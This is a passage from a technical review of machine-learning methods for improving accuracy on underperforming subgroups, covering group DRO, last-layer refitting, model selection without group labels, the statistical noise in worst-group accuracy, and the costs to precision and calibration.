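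Yang and colleagues then balanced the data separately for the two parts of the network, first while it learned features and then while it fitted the final classifier. The next table shows the change in WGA from ERM, in percentage points, and sorts the datasets by their main kind of shift.

| Main kind of shift | Features learned on balanced data | Classifier fitted on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
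| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gain for attribute imbalance is probably zero because, without group labels, a developer can balance only the classes, which are already balanced in datasets like MultiNLI. Group DRO raised WGA on MultiNLI by 12 points when Sagawa and colleagues gave it group labels, so the missing labels may matter more here than the kind of shift. Unseen attributes are a harder problem, because reweighting can't add weight to examples that the training data doesn't contain. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised WGA, and it requires no knowledge of the groups.

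### Patient records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested several of these ideas on the records of about 264,000 hospital patients from three databases. The models predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, or readmission within 30 days. Patients were grouped by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. They compared ordinary training on all patients against separate models for each group, equal sampling of the groups, choosing the model by its performance on the worst-performing group, and five versions of group DRO.

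No approach consistently beat ordinary training. In the largest database, the ordinarily trained model for predicting deaths had an AUC of 0.83 overall, 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44, and 0.73 for both the youngest and the oldest patients. Choosing the model by its worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not improve results for the worst group. Equal sampling was one of the few exceptions, making the predicted risks for Black patients more accurate. When patients were grouped by age, group DRO tended to make predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

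One difficulty is that losses are hard to compare between groups with different death rates. If a share $p$ of a group dies and a model gives every member exactly that probability, its average loss is

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died, compared with 0.7% of those aged 18 to 29. Predicting the group's death rate for every patient gives a loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger. Group DRO would therefore concentrate on the oldest patients even if no model could predict their deaths any better. One of the five versions subtracts this baseline from each group's loss. It did the least harm in the comparison by age but still didn't generally beat ordinary training.

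Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping these groups may require more data or less noisy prediction tasks. They took their groups from demographic records rather than from a search for the model's errors, and the refit may have had no shortcut to remove. The result is a good reason not to rebalance routinely by age, sex or race. It applies less to cases like the chest drains, where the developer knows what the model relies on.

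### Choosing a benchmark that resembles the task

The method that does best on one benchmark can do poorly on another, so a developer can't rely on a single benchmark to choose a method for a new dataset. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that deep feature reweighting, the best method on Waterbirds in the published results of Yang and colleagues, was the second worst on NICO++.

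Researchers have proposed three tests for a benchmark of spurious correlations. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with similar difficulties should rank the methods similarly. ImageNetBG fails all three. ERM's accuracy across ImageNetBG's groups had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds, so the benchmark has hardly any underperforming group to improve.

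For the third test, Bell and colleagues needed a measure of how much a spurious correlation contributes to a task's difficulty. They train one model with ERM and another with every group reweighted to count equally, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{ERM model})}.$$

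$K$ is zero if reweighting makes no difference. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but only 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. Making the backgrounds in Waterbirds noisier lowered $K$, as it should, because a noisy background is a less useful shortcut. MultiNLI failed the third test, though that result is less certain because Bell and colleagues warn that $K$ values from image and text models aren't comparable.

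One proposed way to choose a method is to calculate $K$ for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest value and use the method that did best there. In a test on eight datasets, each treated in turn as the new one, this rule gave the best result on five, including one tie, but its wins were by about one point or less. On MetaShift it chose a method that scored 72.3%, while balanced resampling scored 80.0%. Averaged over the eight datasets, the rule gives a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for always using balanced resampling.

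The recipe therefore does not yet beat a sensible default, and calculating $K$ requires group labels. The more useful lesson is to check whether reweighting improves the worst group at all before trying anything more complicated. Rankings on NICO++ may also be unreliable, because Group DRO's score there was exactly one third, which suggests that the worst group contains only a few test images.

### When the minority has eight examples

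Waterbirds has 56 training images and 133 validation images of waterbirds on land. Delzer and Bender allowed far fewer. In eight of their nine experiments, each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation, out of 1,000 images in total. The tasks were:

- judging the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut
- recognising a smile, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut
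- recognising blond hair, with gender as the shortcut
- finding cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, with each hospital's colour tint as the shortcut.

Each task had two versions, one in which both classes had a minority group and one in which only one class did. The ninth experiment used 1,507 images of ovarian follicles. The network had to predict each follicle's maturity, which is strongly correlated with its size in this collection.

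The study started from networks that had already learned the shortcut, and tried to correct them with deep feature reweighting, group DRO and three methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour. The first of the three, P-ClArC, estimates the direction $v$ in which the shortcut moves an image's features. It then replaces the features $h$ with

$$h'=h-v\,v^\top(h-\bar h),$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\bar h$ is the average for images without the shortcut. After this step, the later layers can no longer tell along $v$ whether the shortcut is present. RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and adds a penalty to the loss when the network's output changes along $v$.

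Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new training images. A generator alters each image slightly until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If the generator has only darkened the watermark and the person still isn't smiling, the altered image joins the training set with its original label, as an example of the rare combination. CFKD then fine-tunes the last layer on the enlarged set.

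The next table shows averages of the published results, in per cent. The last two columns cover the five experiments in which Delzer and Bender also obtained usable group labels by clustering heatmaps.

| Method | WGA, nine experiments, true labels | Adjusted accuracy, nine experiments, true labels | Adjusted accuracy, five experiments, true labels | Adjusted accuracy, five experiments, clustered labels |
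|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 35.8 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 48.4 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 47.9 | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 63.4 | 84.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

CFKD had the highest adjusted accuracy in six of the nine experiments, and it was the only method that clearly helped on the blond-hair task. On one version of the tissue task, it left adjusted accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find the cause, because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes an expert.

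The comparison favoured CFKD because its teacher, a network trained on balanced data, provided information about the minority groups that the other methods lacked. In practice the teacher would be a person, who would have to judge four altered versions of every image, or about 4,000 judgements for a set of 1,000 images. Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD, so an independent test would be valuable.

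Deep feature reweighting had no held-out data, so in most experiments it refit the last layer on 32 training images that the network already classified perfectly, leaving almost no loss to reduce. On the follicles, where each group contributed 93 images and the network still misclassified some of them, adjusted accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

Clustering was of limited help. It recovered the groups almost perfectly for the simple squares, but in the smiling task only six of the 30 images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. For blond hair, the clusters followed background colour instead of gender. Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never succeeded. The researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand on a map of the heatmaps, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for.

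With two validation images per minority group, luck can also decide which model is selected. A model that correctly classifies half the images in each of two minority groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation images right. In a search over 100 such models, about six would do so. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC needed large searches of this kind, and their validation scores were often higher than their test scores. For a developer with so few examples, finding another 50 from the rare group may help more than a better algorithm.

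### Groups that nobody listed

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that when only some groups are labelled, group DRO can produce a model that does worse on a group left out of its list than a model trained with ERM.

With two groups, ERM minimizes $\pi_1L_1+\pi_2L_2$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the groups' shares of the population. If the developer knows only about group 2 and finds a model with a lower $L_2$, then $L_1$ must be higher than before, because the total can't fall below ERM's minimum. With more groups, the proof shows only that this can happen to some omitted group, unless ERM is already optimal for the listed ones. The proof also concerns expected loss with unlimited data, and doesn't establish how much accuracy a real omitted group would lose.

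Their own method, MARLA, doesn't need a list. Like automatic feature reweighting, it gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct class the network considers unlikely. It then finds the $k$ directions in which the features of these weighted examples vary most, and changes the network's scores $f(x)$ only along those directions:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top z(x).$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of features, the columns of $V_k$ are the chosen directions, and $A$ is a small matrix that the method learns. Restricting the change this way limits overfitting. On CheXpert, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 56.4% for refitting the whole last layer.

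Without group labels, MARLA had the highest WGA on five of seven datasets. It reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA, where ERM had 69.1% and 57.6%. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, WGA rose from 72.1% to 78.2%. The team also tested the methods with partial knowledge of the groups. On CivilComments, for example, they tuned each method using one identity, such as Muslim, and measured WGA over all the identities. MARLA scored between 65.2% and 66.8%, and ERM scored 48.0%. Group DRO was about as good as MARLA when the known identity was Black, and two to four points behind for the other two identities tested.

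The results on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, show that refitting can harm a model that already works. ERM was 93.3% accurate on its worst group. Without group labels, Just Train Twice lowered this to 67.2% and automatic feature reweighting lowered it to 52.7%. Tuning with every group label reduced the damage, but the two methods still reached only 90.2% and 87.6%. MARLA reached 94.2% without labels, but its difference from ERM is within the variation between runs. These are the inventors' own comparisons, but the failures on GRACE are consistent with results on the skin-lesion photographs, where giving extra weight to a model's mistakes also did harm.

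### Models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. TabPFN, a well-known example, receives the labelled rows of the new table along with the row to be classified. It gives each labelled row an attention weight, and the probability of a class is the total weight on the rows with that label. The prediction for a member of a rare group may therefore depend mostly on rows from other groups.

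Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, adjust these weights. If $u$ is the vector that represents the new row and $k_i$ the one for labelled row $i$, the adjusted weight is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,k_i^\top(u\odot s(u))}}{\sum_j e^{\,k_j^\top(u\odot s(u))}},$$

where $s(u)$ is a small network that rescales each number in $u$. The method clusters the rows within each class, as GEORGE does, and trains only $s$ by group DRO on the clusters. This changes 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. In a simulation with two groups that each made up 5% of the training data, the typical minority row had given 23% of its attention to its own group. After the adjustment, it gave 56%.

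On five public tables, including census and bank-marketing data, the method raised average worst-group accuracy (WGA) from 47.9% to 72.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.0%, and GEORGE, which trains its own network, reached 62.9%. Adjusted accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%, but it weights the groups equally, so ordinary average accuracy could still have fallen. The method also raised average WGA on these tables by 15 to 22 points for four other foundation models.

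The gains were much smaller on a newer set of census data, where the task is to predict income in three US states. Average WGA within the states rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, where TabPFN's WGA was already 77.0%, the method lowered it to 70.9%. A second version, which compares predictions based on different subsets of the rows, lowered it to 72.8%. As with GRACE, the harm occurred where the original model had the least room to improve.

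### Weak skills in language models

For a large language model, the groups are often skills or topics, such as a branch of algebra or a programming library. *EvalTree* (2025) arranges a benchmark's questions into a tree of increasingly specific capabilities and looks for branches with low accuracy. With a threshold of 40%, it found nine weaknesses on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and five on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks. A language model then wrote new questions aimed at those weaknesses. Fine-tuning on 128 of these examples worked better than fine-tuning on 128 from other strategies, such as describing the benchmark's subject in general terms.

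This is evidence that the choice of training examples matters, but the problem differs from refitting an image classifier. The classifier that misses blond men usually has the right features and gives them too little weight, whereas a language model that fails at a branch of algebra may never have learned it, in which case the new examples have to teach the skill.

*CRAFT* (2026) finds weaknesses in longer answers, which can't be marked just right or wrong. It checks each answer against a list of criteria and clusters the failures to identify weak capabilities. For each one, it generates 40 prompts, and a teacher model supplies the answers for fine-tuning. The quality of the refit depends on the teacher as well as the diagnosis, because a teacher with the same weakness would pass on its mistakes.

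Training on synthetic data that isn't aimed at a model's weaknesses can widen the gaps between its strong and weak skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimated the individual skills of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after repeated rounds of such training. Strong skills tended to improve further, while weak ones often improved little or got worse. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on one weak topic should therefore measure the other topics separately, since the overall score could rise even if some of them get worse.

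## How is a refitted model chosen without group labels?

Refitting produces many candidate models, because a developer tries different learning rates, penalties and other settings and saves the network at several points in each run. The developer usually keeps the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA) on a validation set, and measuring WGA requires group labels. Many methods described as needing no group labels train without them but still use them to choose a model. Liu and colleagues, for example, tuned Just Train Twice this way.

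Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this matters by selecting models in two ways. The table gives test WGA in per cent, averaged over CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by validation WGA | Chosen by average validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
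| Subsampling groups | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

ERM selected with group labels beat group DRO selected without them, even though group DRO had a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice did worse than ERM once it no longer had group labels for validation. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its guessed groups for the training examples were often wrong, but validation worst-group accuracy dropped much less, as long as tuning focused on worst-group validation loss.

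### Choosing by class accuracy

A developer who has only class labels can choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with five others for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how far test worst-group accuracy (WGA) under each rule fell below that of a perfect choice, in points averaged over many training methods.

| Rule | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMICNotes | MIMIC-CXR | MetaShift | Average |
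|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Highest overall AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
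| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Most of the difference comes from class imbalance. On the four datasets where one class is much rarer, choosing by overall accuracy lost 21 points on average, compared with 3.5 on MIMIC-CXR and MetaShift. The worst group often belongs to the rare class, which has little effect on overall accuracy. Some choices were also much worse than average. On CelebA, the worst-class rule's loss had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the rule must have lost far more than 5 points for some models.

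The rule works badly when the weak group is a small part of its class. In CelebA's validation set, 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men. Suppose blond hair is the worst class for both of these models:

| Model | Blond women | Blond men | All blond people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 40% | 88.9% |
| B | 88% | 80% | 87.5% |

The worst-class rule selects model A, whose accuracy on blond men is half that of model B. If the weak group makes up a share $\pi$ of its class, a one-point gain on the rest of the class cancels a loss of $(1-\pi)/\pi$ points on the group. That loss is about 16 points for blond men and 4 points for the pneumothorax cases without a drain, which make up a fifth of their class.

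The rule fails when the weak group is inside a class that does well overall. Suppose one class has 85% accuracy and the other 95%, and a group with 40% accuracy makes up 5% of the better class. If a refitted model got every member of that group wrong, the better class would still have 93% accuracy. The worst-class accuracy would stay at 85%, so the rule would give no reason to reject the model.

### Choosing by pseudo-groups

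Pseudo-groups can distinguish subgroups within a class, which class labels cannot do. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) describes an early rule that assigns each validation example to the nearest group inferred in training. The rule then gives the example the same weight as training examples with that group and label, and selects the model that does best on the reweighted validation set. GEORGE's worst-cluster accuracy and XRM's validation pseudo-groups are also used to select models without group labels.

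Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, get their groups from a deliberately simple classifier. They usually start with a network that has learned features from the images alone, without class labels, and fit a linear classifier on top. (For Waterbirds they used a network pretrained on ImageNet.) They then sort the validation examples by true class $y$ and by the simple classifier's prediction $\hat y$. Waterbirds that it calls landbirds, for example, are probably on land. With $K$ classes there are $K^2$ such sets, $S_{y,\hat y}$, and each candidate model gets the score

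$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\hat y}\mathrm{accuracy}(S_{y,\hat y}).$$

For tasks with few classes, including Waterbirds and CelebA, they used the lowest of these accuracies instead of the average.

Their method reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without group labels at any stage. ERM scored 72.6% and 47.2% without validation group labels. The best method in their comparison that used group labels only for validation reached 90.5% and 88.1%. The gain over ERM can't be attributed to the selection rule alone, because their training method also uses the simple classifier's predictions.

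A more direct test measured the correlation between the rule's scores and test accuracy across many settings, using small photographs in which the type of image corruption was the shortcut. The correlation was 0.82 when the simple classifier used features learned without labels, and 0.69 when an ordinary supervised network replaced that classifier. A supervised network can fit the training set entirely. Its predictions are then a poor guide to the shortcut, so the rule measures ordinary accuracy on data where the shortcut still works.

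Validation data also cannot help with groups it does not contain. In another experiment, Tsirigotis and colleagues trained networks to recognise an object's shape, but left half of the shape and colour combinations out of both the training and validation sets. Adjusted accuracy was 47.7% for ERM and 46.0% for group DRO, which had group labels for both sets. Their method reached 80.5%, which they attribute to the pretrained features.

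The accuracy lost by selecting models with pseudo-groups depends on the refitting method. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) used EIIL's environments as pseudo-groups to select models for two methods that refit the last layer. Deep feature reweighting reached 92.2% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, close to its published 92.9% and 88.3% with true group labels. Automatic feature reweighting reached only 82.6% and 72.5%, compared with a published 90.4% and 82.0%. Deep feature reweighting has only one setting to tune, which may be why its accuracy fell less with imperfect groups.

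### A tolerance for sampling error

Neural classification trees split each class into easy and hard branches, and someone has to decide how many rounds of splitting to keep. Garg and colleagues decide by pseudo-WGA. They sort validation images by the branch that the model predicts for them, always using the branches from the second round so that the groups stay large, and take the lowest accuracy among these groups. A deeper tree is acceptable if its pseudo-WGA, $A_t$, satisfies

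$$A_t\ \ge\ A_{\text{best}}-1.96\sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{best}}(1-A_{\text{best}})}{n}},$$

where $A_{\text{best}}$ is the best value so far and $n$ is the number of images in the worst group. If the tree fails this test, splitting stops and the method returns the round with the highest pseudo-WGA. With a best value of 80% and 100 images, the tolerance is 7.8 points, so a tree at 73% passes and one at 71% fails. With 25 images it is 15.7 points, and the rule would accept a much larger decline.

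Garg and colleagues checked whether pseudo-WGA ranked models in the same order as true WGA during training. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on coloured digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on the skin-lesion photographs, where both measures were AUCs. The correlation was only 0.43 on the handwritten digits with few 8s. The first network already recognised many of the 8s, so the hard branch did not match the rare group as closely.

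Even when pseudo-WGA ranks models correctly, it can be far from the true WGA. After the second round on CelebA, pseudo-WGA was 70.2% on the validation set, while true WGA on the test set was 86.1%. One reason is that the groups come from the model's own predictions, so pseudo-WGA measures how often the predictions in a branch are correct, while WGA measures what share of a group's members the model classifies correctly. A developer can use pseudo-WGA to choose between models but should not report it as the accuracy of the worst group.

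### Choosing after the last layer is refitted

A network's worst-group accuracy (WGA) before its last layer is refitted can be a poor guide to its WGA afterwards. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves several versions of the network during training, refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the version with the highest validation WGA after refitting.

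On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (WGA) across four ways of training the network ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting, but only from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The network that started at 69.0% finished at 90.6%, slightly ahead of one that started at 78.9%. On CelebA, refitting a single saved version gave a WGA of 86.9%. Choosing among several refitted versions gave 89.3% when they came from fixed points in training and 89.9% when they came from random points, so having several to choose from mattered more than where they came from.

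ProME uses no group labels to train the network, but it needs true group labels on the validation set to refit the last layer and choose among the refitted versions. Wang and colleagues also rank these versions on the same validation images they used to fit the last layers. A version that has overfitted those images could rank first, and its validation WGA will tend to be too high. Setting aside some labelled images for the ranking would avoid this but leave fewer for refitting.

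### How noisy is measured WGA?

Even with true group labels, the choice is unreliable if too few examples are labeled. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% accuracy, this is 4 points with 100 examples, about 13 points with 10, and 3.5 points with the 133 waterbirds on land in the usual Waterbirds validation set. With two images, as in most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, one image changes the measured accuracy by 50 points.

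Taking the minimum over several groups biases the estimate downward, because the lowest score often comes from a group that scored below its true accuracy by chance. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate on every group. With 100 examples per group, its measured WGA would average about 76% for four groups, 73% for 16 and 70% for 64. With four groups of 10 examples each, it would average about 67%.

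Chance can also change which group comes last. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) studies coverage, meaning how often a set of possible answers includes the correct one. When each group had its own threshold for including an answer, the group that most often had the lowest coverage did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations. With four groups, each would come last 25% of the time by chance. A developer who keeps refitting to help whichever group came last may be responding to noise.

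Selecting the best of many candidates creates a bias in the other direction. If 50 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on a group, and their errors on 100 validation examples are independent, the highest measured accuracy will average about 89%. Real candidates share many errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but the selected model still needs to be evaluated on a fresh test set.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) shows how these problems affect tuning when there are many groups. The researchers redrew photographs in different visual styles and paired each class with one style in most of the training data. Eight classes and eight styles make 64 groups, and in the texture images each group had at most about 24 validation images. The researchers trained models by subsampling and chose the settings by overall accuracy, by WGA, or by the average accuracy of the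 three worst groups. With four or more classes and styles, choosing by the three-group average gave the highest WGA on the test set. With eight, even choosing by overall accuracy worked slightly better than choosing by WGA.

That last result is consistent with the 15-point loss in Yang's comparison because Mussard and colleagues had balanced the styles in their validation set, so rare combinations counted far more towards overall accuracy than they did in training. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies prediction for many groups at once, also found that tuning on overall loss was often more reliable when validation data was scarce. It recommends tuning on worst-group loss only when there is enough data to measure it. On an unbalanced validation set, adjusted accuracy is a reasonable compromise, since no single group determines it.

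### How many labelled examples are enough?

The number of examples needed from the weak group depends on the size of the difference the developer wants to detect. The next table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. It assumes each model is tested on different examples. Testing both models on the same examples usually requires fewer.

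| Accuracy of the two models on the group | Examples per model |
|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 22 |
| 60% and 80% | 81 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,100 |

Twenty or thirty labelled examples from a suspected group are therefore enough to reveal a failure as large as the one on blond men, and to confirm that refitting has largely fixed it. That is far too few to choose between two refitting methods that differ by a few points. If a single model's true accuracy is near 80%, a developer needs about 60 examples to estimate it to within 10 points with 95% confidence, and about 250 to estimate it to within 5 points.

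Finding these examples may take longer than labelling them, as with the blond men in CelebA. Searching the model's mistakes first would be faster, but the measured accuracy would be too low because the sample would leave out many examples that the model classified correctly. A pseudo-group built from the model's mistakes has the same problem. The developer can use it to check that a group exists, then draw the validation examples from the whole class.

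## What do gains on the worst group cost elsewhere?

A refitted model often makes new mistakes on examples that the old one got right. Comparing worst-group accuracy (WGA) with average accuracy gives a first idea of how many. In June 2026, Garg and colleagues listed both for nine methods. The table shows WGA and then average accuracy, in per cent, for seven of them.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Handwritten digits | Coloured digits |
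|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 / 97.3 | 40.3 / 95.7 | 93.9 / 98.7 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| Group DRO | 90.7 / 92.7 | 89.3 / 92.8 | 96.8 / 98.0 | 78.5 / 90.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.1 / 96.7 | 86.9 / 91.1 | 97.1 / 97.8 | Not tested |
| Heatmap clusters (ExMap) | 92.5 / 96.0 | 84.4 / 91.8 | 96.7 / 97.6 | Not tested |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 92.2 / 98.5 | 74.5 / 90.2 |
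| EIIL | 87.3 / 93.1 | 81.3 / 89.5 | 94.0 / 97.6 | 72.8 / 90.7 |
| Neural classification trees | 88.0 / 92.8 | 86.1 / 88.4 | 93.7 / 97.5 | 72.9 / 88.4 |

Garg and colleagues copied all the Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured-digit figures from earlier papers, except the results for their own trees. Different teams produced the rows with different tuning, so a gap of a point or two between them means little.

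On CelebA, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 49 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 2.9. The test set has 19,962 people, of whom 180 are blond men. If blond men were the worst group both with and without group DRO, it classified about 88 more of them correctly and made about 670 more mistakes on everyone else.

The other five refitting methods in the table did worse than group DRO on both CelebA measures. Just Train Twice, for example, lost 7.7 points on average and gained less on the worst group. Part of that loss is therefore not a price that blond men's gains require. (GEORGE, at 53.7% and 94.6%, lost little and gained little.)

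Sagawa and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training both ERM and group DRO themselves with matching regularisation. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. With a strong regularisation penalty on Waterbirds, it was 0.9 points higher than ERM's, at 96.6%. But ERM without the strong penalty reached 97.3%, so whether group DRO raises or lowers average accuracy depends on which ERM model it is compared with.

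On the coloured digits, average accuracy rose by 70 points. In training, 99.5% of the images had the usual colour for their class, while in the test set colour was unrelated to class. With five classes and five colours, a network that classifies by colour is right on about one in five test images.

### How the test mix changes the cost

Suppose a refit lowers accuracy on the majority by $c$ points and raises it on the minority by $b$ points. If the minority makes up a share $p$ of the test data, average accuracy changes by

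$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c,$$

which is positive when $p$ is greater than $c/(b+c)$.

If a refit lowers majority accuracy from 98% to 95% and raises minority accuracy from 60% to 85%, its effect on average accuracy depends on the minority's share of the data. With a 5% minority, the average falls from 96.1% to 94.5%, and with equal groups it rises from 79% to 90%. The break-even share is about 10.7%. For group DRO on CelebA, the break-even share is about 6%, and blond men make up less than 1% of the test set, well below that share.

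The Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds, so a plain average over its images would measure accuracy as if the background gave no clue to the label. Researchers therefore usually measure accuracy on each of the four groups and weight the results by the groups' shares of the training set. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes this procedure, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also weights its averages by training proportions.

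ERM's 97.3% accuracy is possible only with such weights. The smallest groups each make up 11% of the test images, so a network that gets only 63.3% of any group right can score at most 95.9% without weighting, even if it classifies every other group perfectly.

*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) reports average accuracy on Waterbirds for two mixes of the groups. On the training mix, group DRO scored 93.0%, 5.1 points below ERM's 98.1%. On an equal mix, group DRO scored 91.7%, 3.6 points above ERM's 88.1%.

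A developer may have a rough idea of the future mix without knowing it exactly. For this case Wei and colleagues propose a measure between the average and the minimum, called δ-worst accuracy:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{accuracy}_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(g,r)\le\delta,$$

where $r$ is the expected mix and $D$ measures how far another mix $g$ is from it. With $\delta=0$ this is the average accuracy on the expected mix, and with a large enough $\delta$ it is WGA. In the example above, suppose the developer expects a 10% minority but thinks anything from 5% to 20% is possible. The worst case for both models is 20%, where the old one scores 90.4% and the refitted one 93.0%. The refit is then the safer choice, although it would lose 1.6 points if the minority turned out to be 5%.

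These averages don't account for changes within a group. *Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods it tested.

### More detections, more false alarms

A model's accuracy on patients with a disease, also called recall, is the share of them it detects. The number of healthy people the model flags doesn't affect recall, but it does affect precision, which is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct.

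Yang and colleagues found that, across the models in their benchmark, adjusted accuracy rose with WGA, but worst-case precision (the lowest precision) fell almost linearly as WGA rose. They single out medical diagnosis as a setting where this loss of precision is alarming.

Consider a test set of 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease, with the sick and the healthy as the two groups:

| | Original model | Refitted model |
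|---|---|---|
| Cases detected | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms | 10 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | 97% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | 32% |

The refitted model finds 15 more cases but raises 85 more false alarms, or between five and six for each extra case. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm means that a radiologist takes a second look at an X-ray, but probably not if it means surgery.

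A balanced test set would hide most of this. With 500 sick and 500 healthy people and the same error rates, the refitted model's precision would be 90%. Precision shows how often positive results will be correct in a clinic only if it is calculated with that clinic's share of sick patients.

Yang and colleagues found a correlation across trained models, and a particular refit can be an exception. If the new model detected 45 cases with the original 10 false alarms, precision would rise to 82%. But many refits give a rare class more weight, which can make a model predict that class more often without recognising it any better. For instance, giving CelebA's four groups equal weight raises blond people's share of the total weight from 15% to 50%.

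A developer can check for this by lowering the original model's decision threshold until it also detects 45 cases. If it then produces about 95 false alarms, the refit had the same effect as lowering the threshold, which takes a few seconds and no training.

### What happens to the probabilities

Many models give a probability as well as a class. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 30% of the people given a 30% probability of having a disease should have it. A model can have high worst-group accuracy (WGA) and badly calibrated probabilities.

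Wei and colleagues derive what reweighting does to the scores in an ideal case. Let $\pi_y$ be the share of class $y$ in the original data and $\eta_y(x)$ the true probability of that class for input $x$. The best model for robust training on classes, under a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, gives scores

$$f_y(x)\ \propto\ \frac{g_y}{\pi_y}\,\eta_y(x),$$

where $g_y$ is the weight of the class in the worst mix that training considers.

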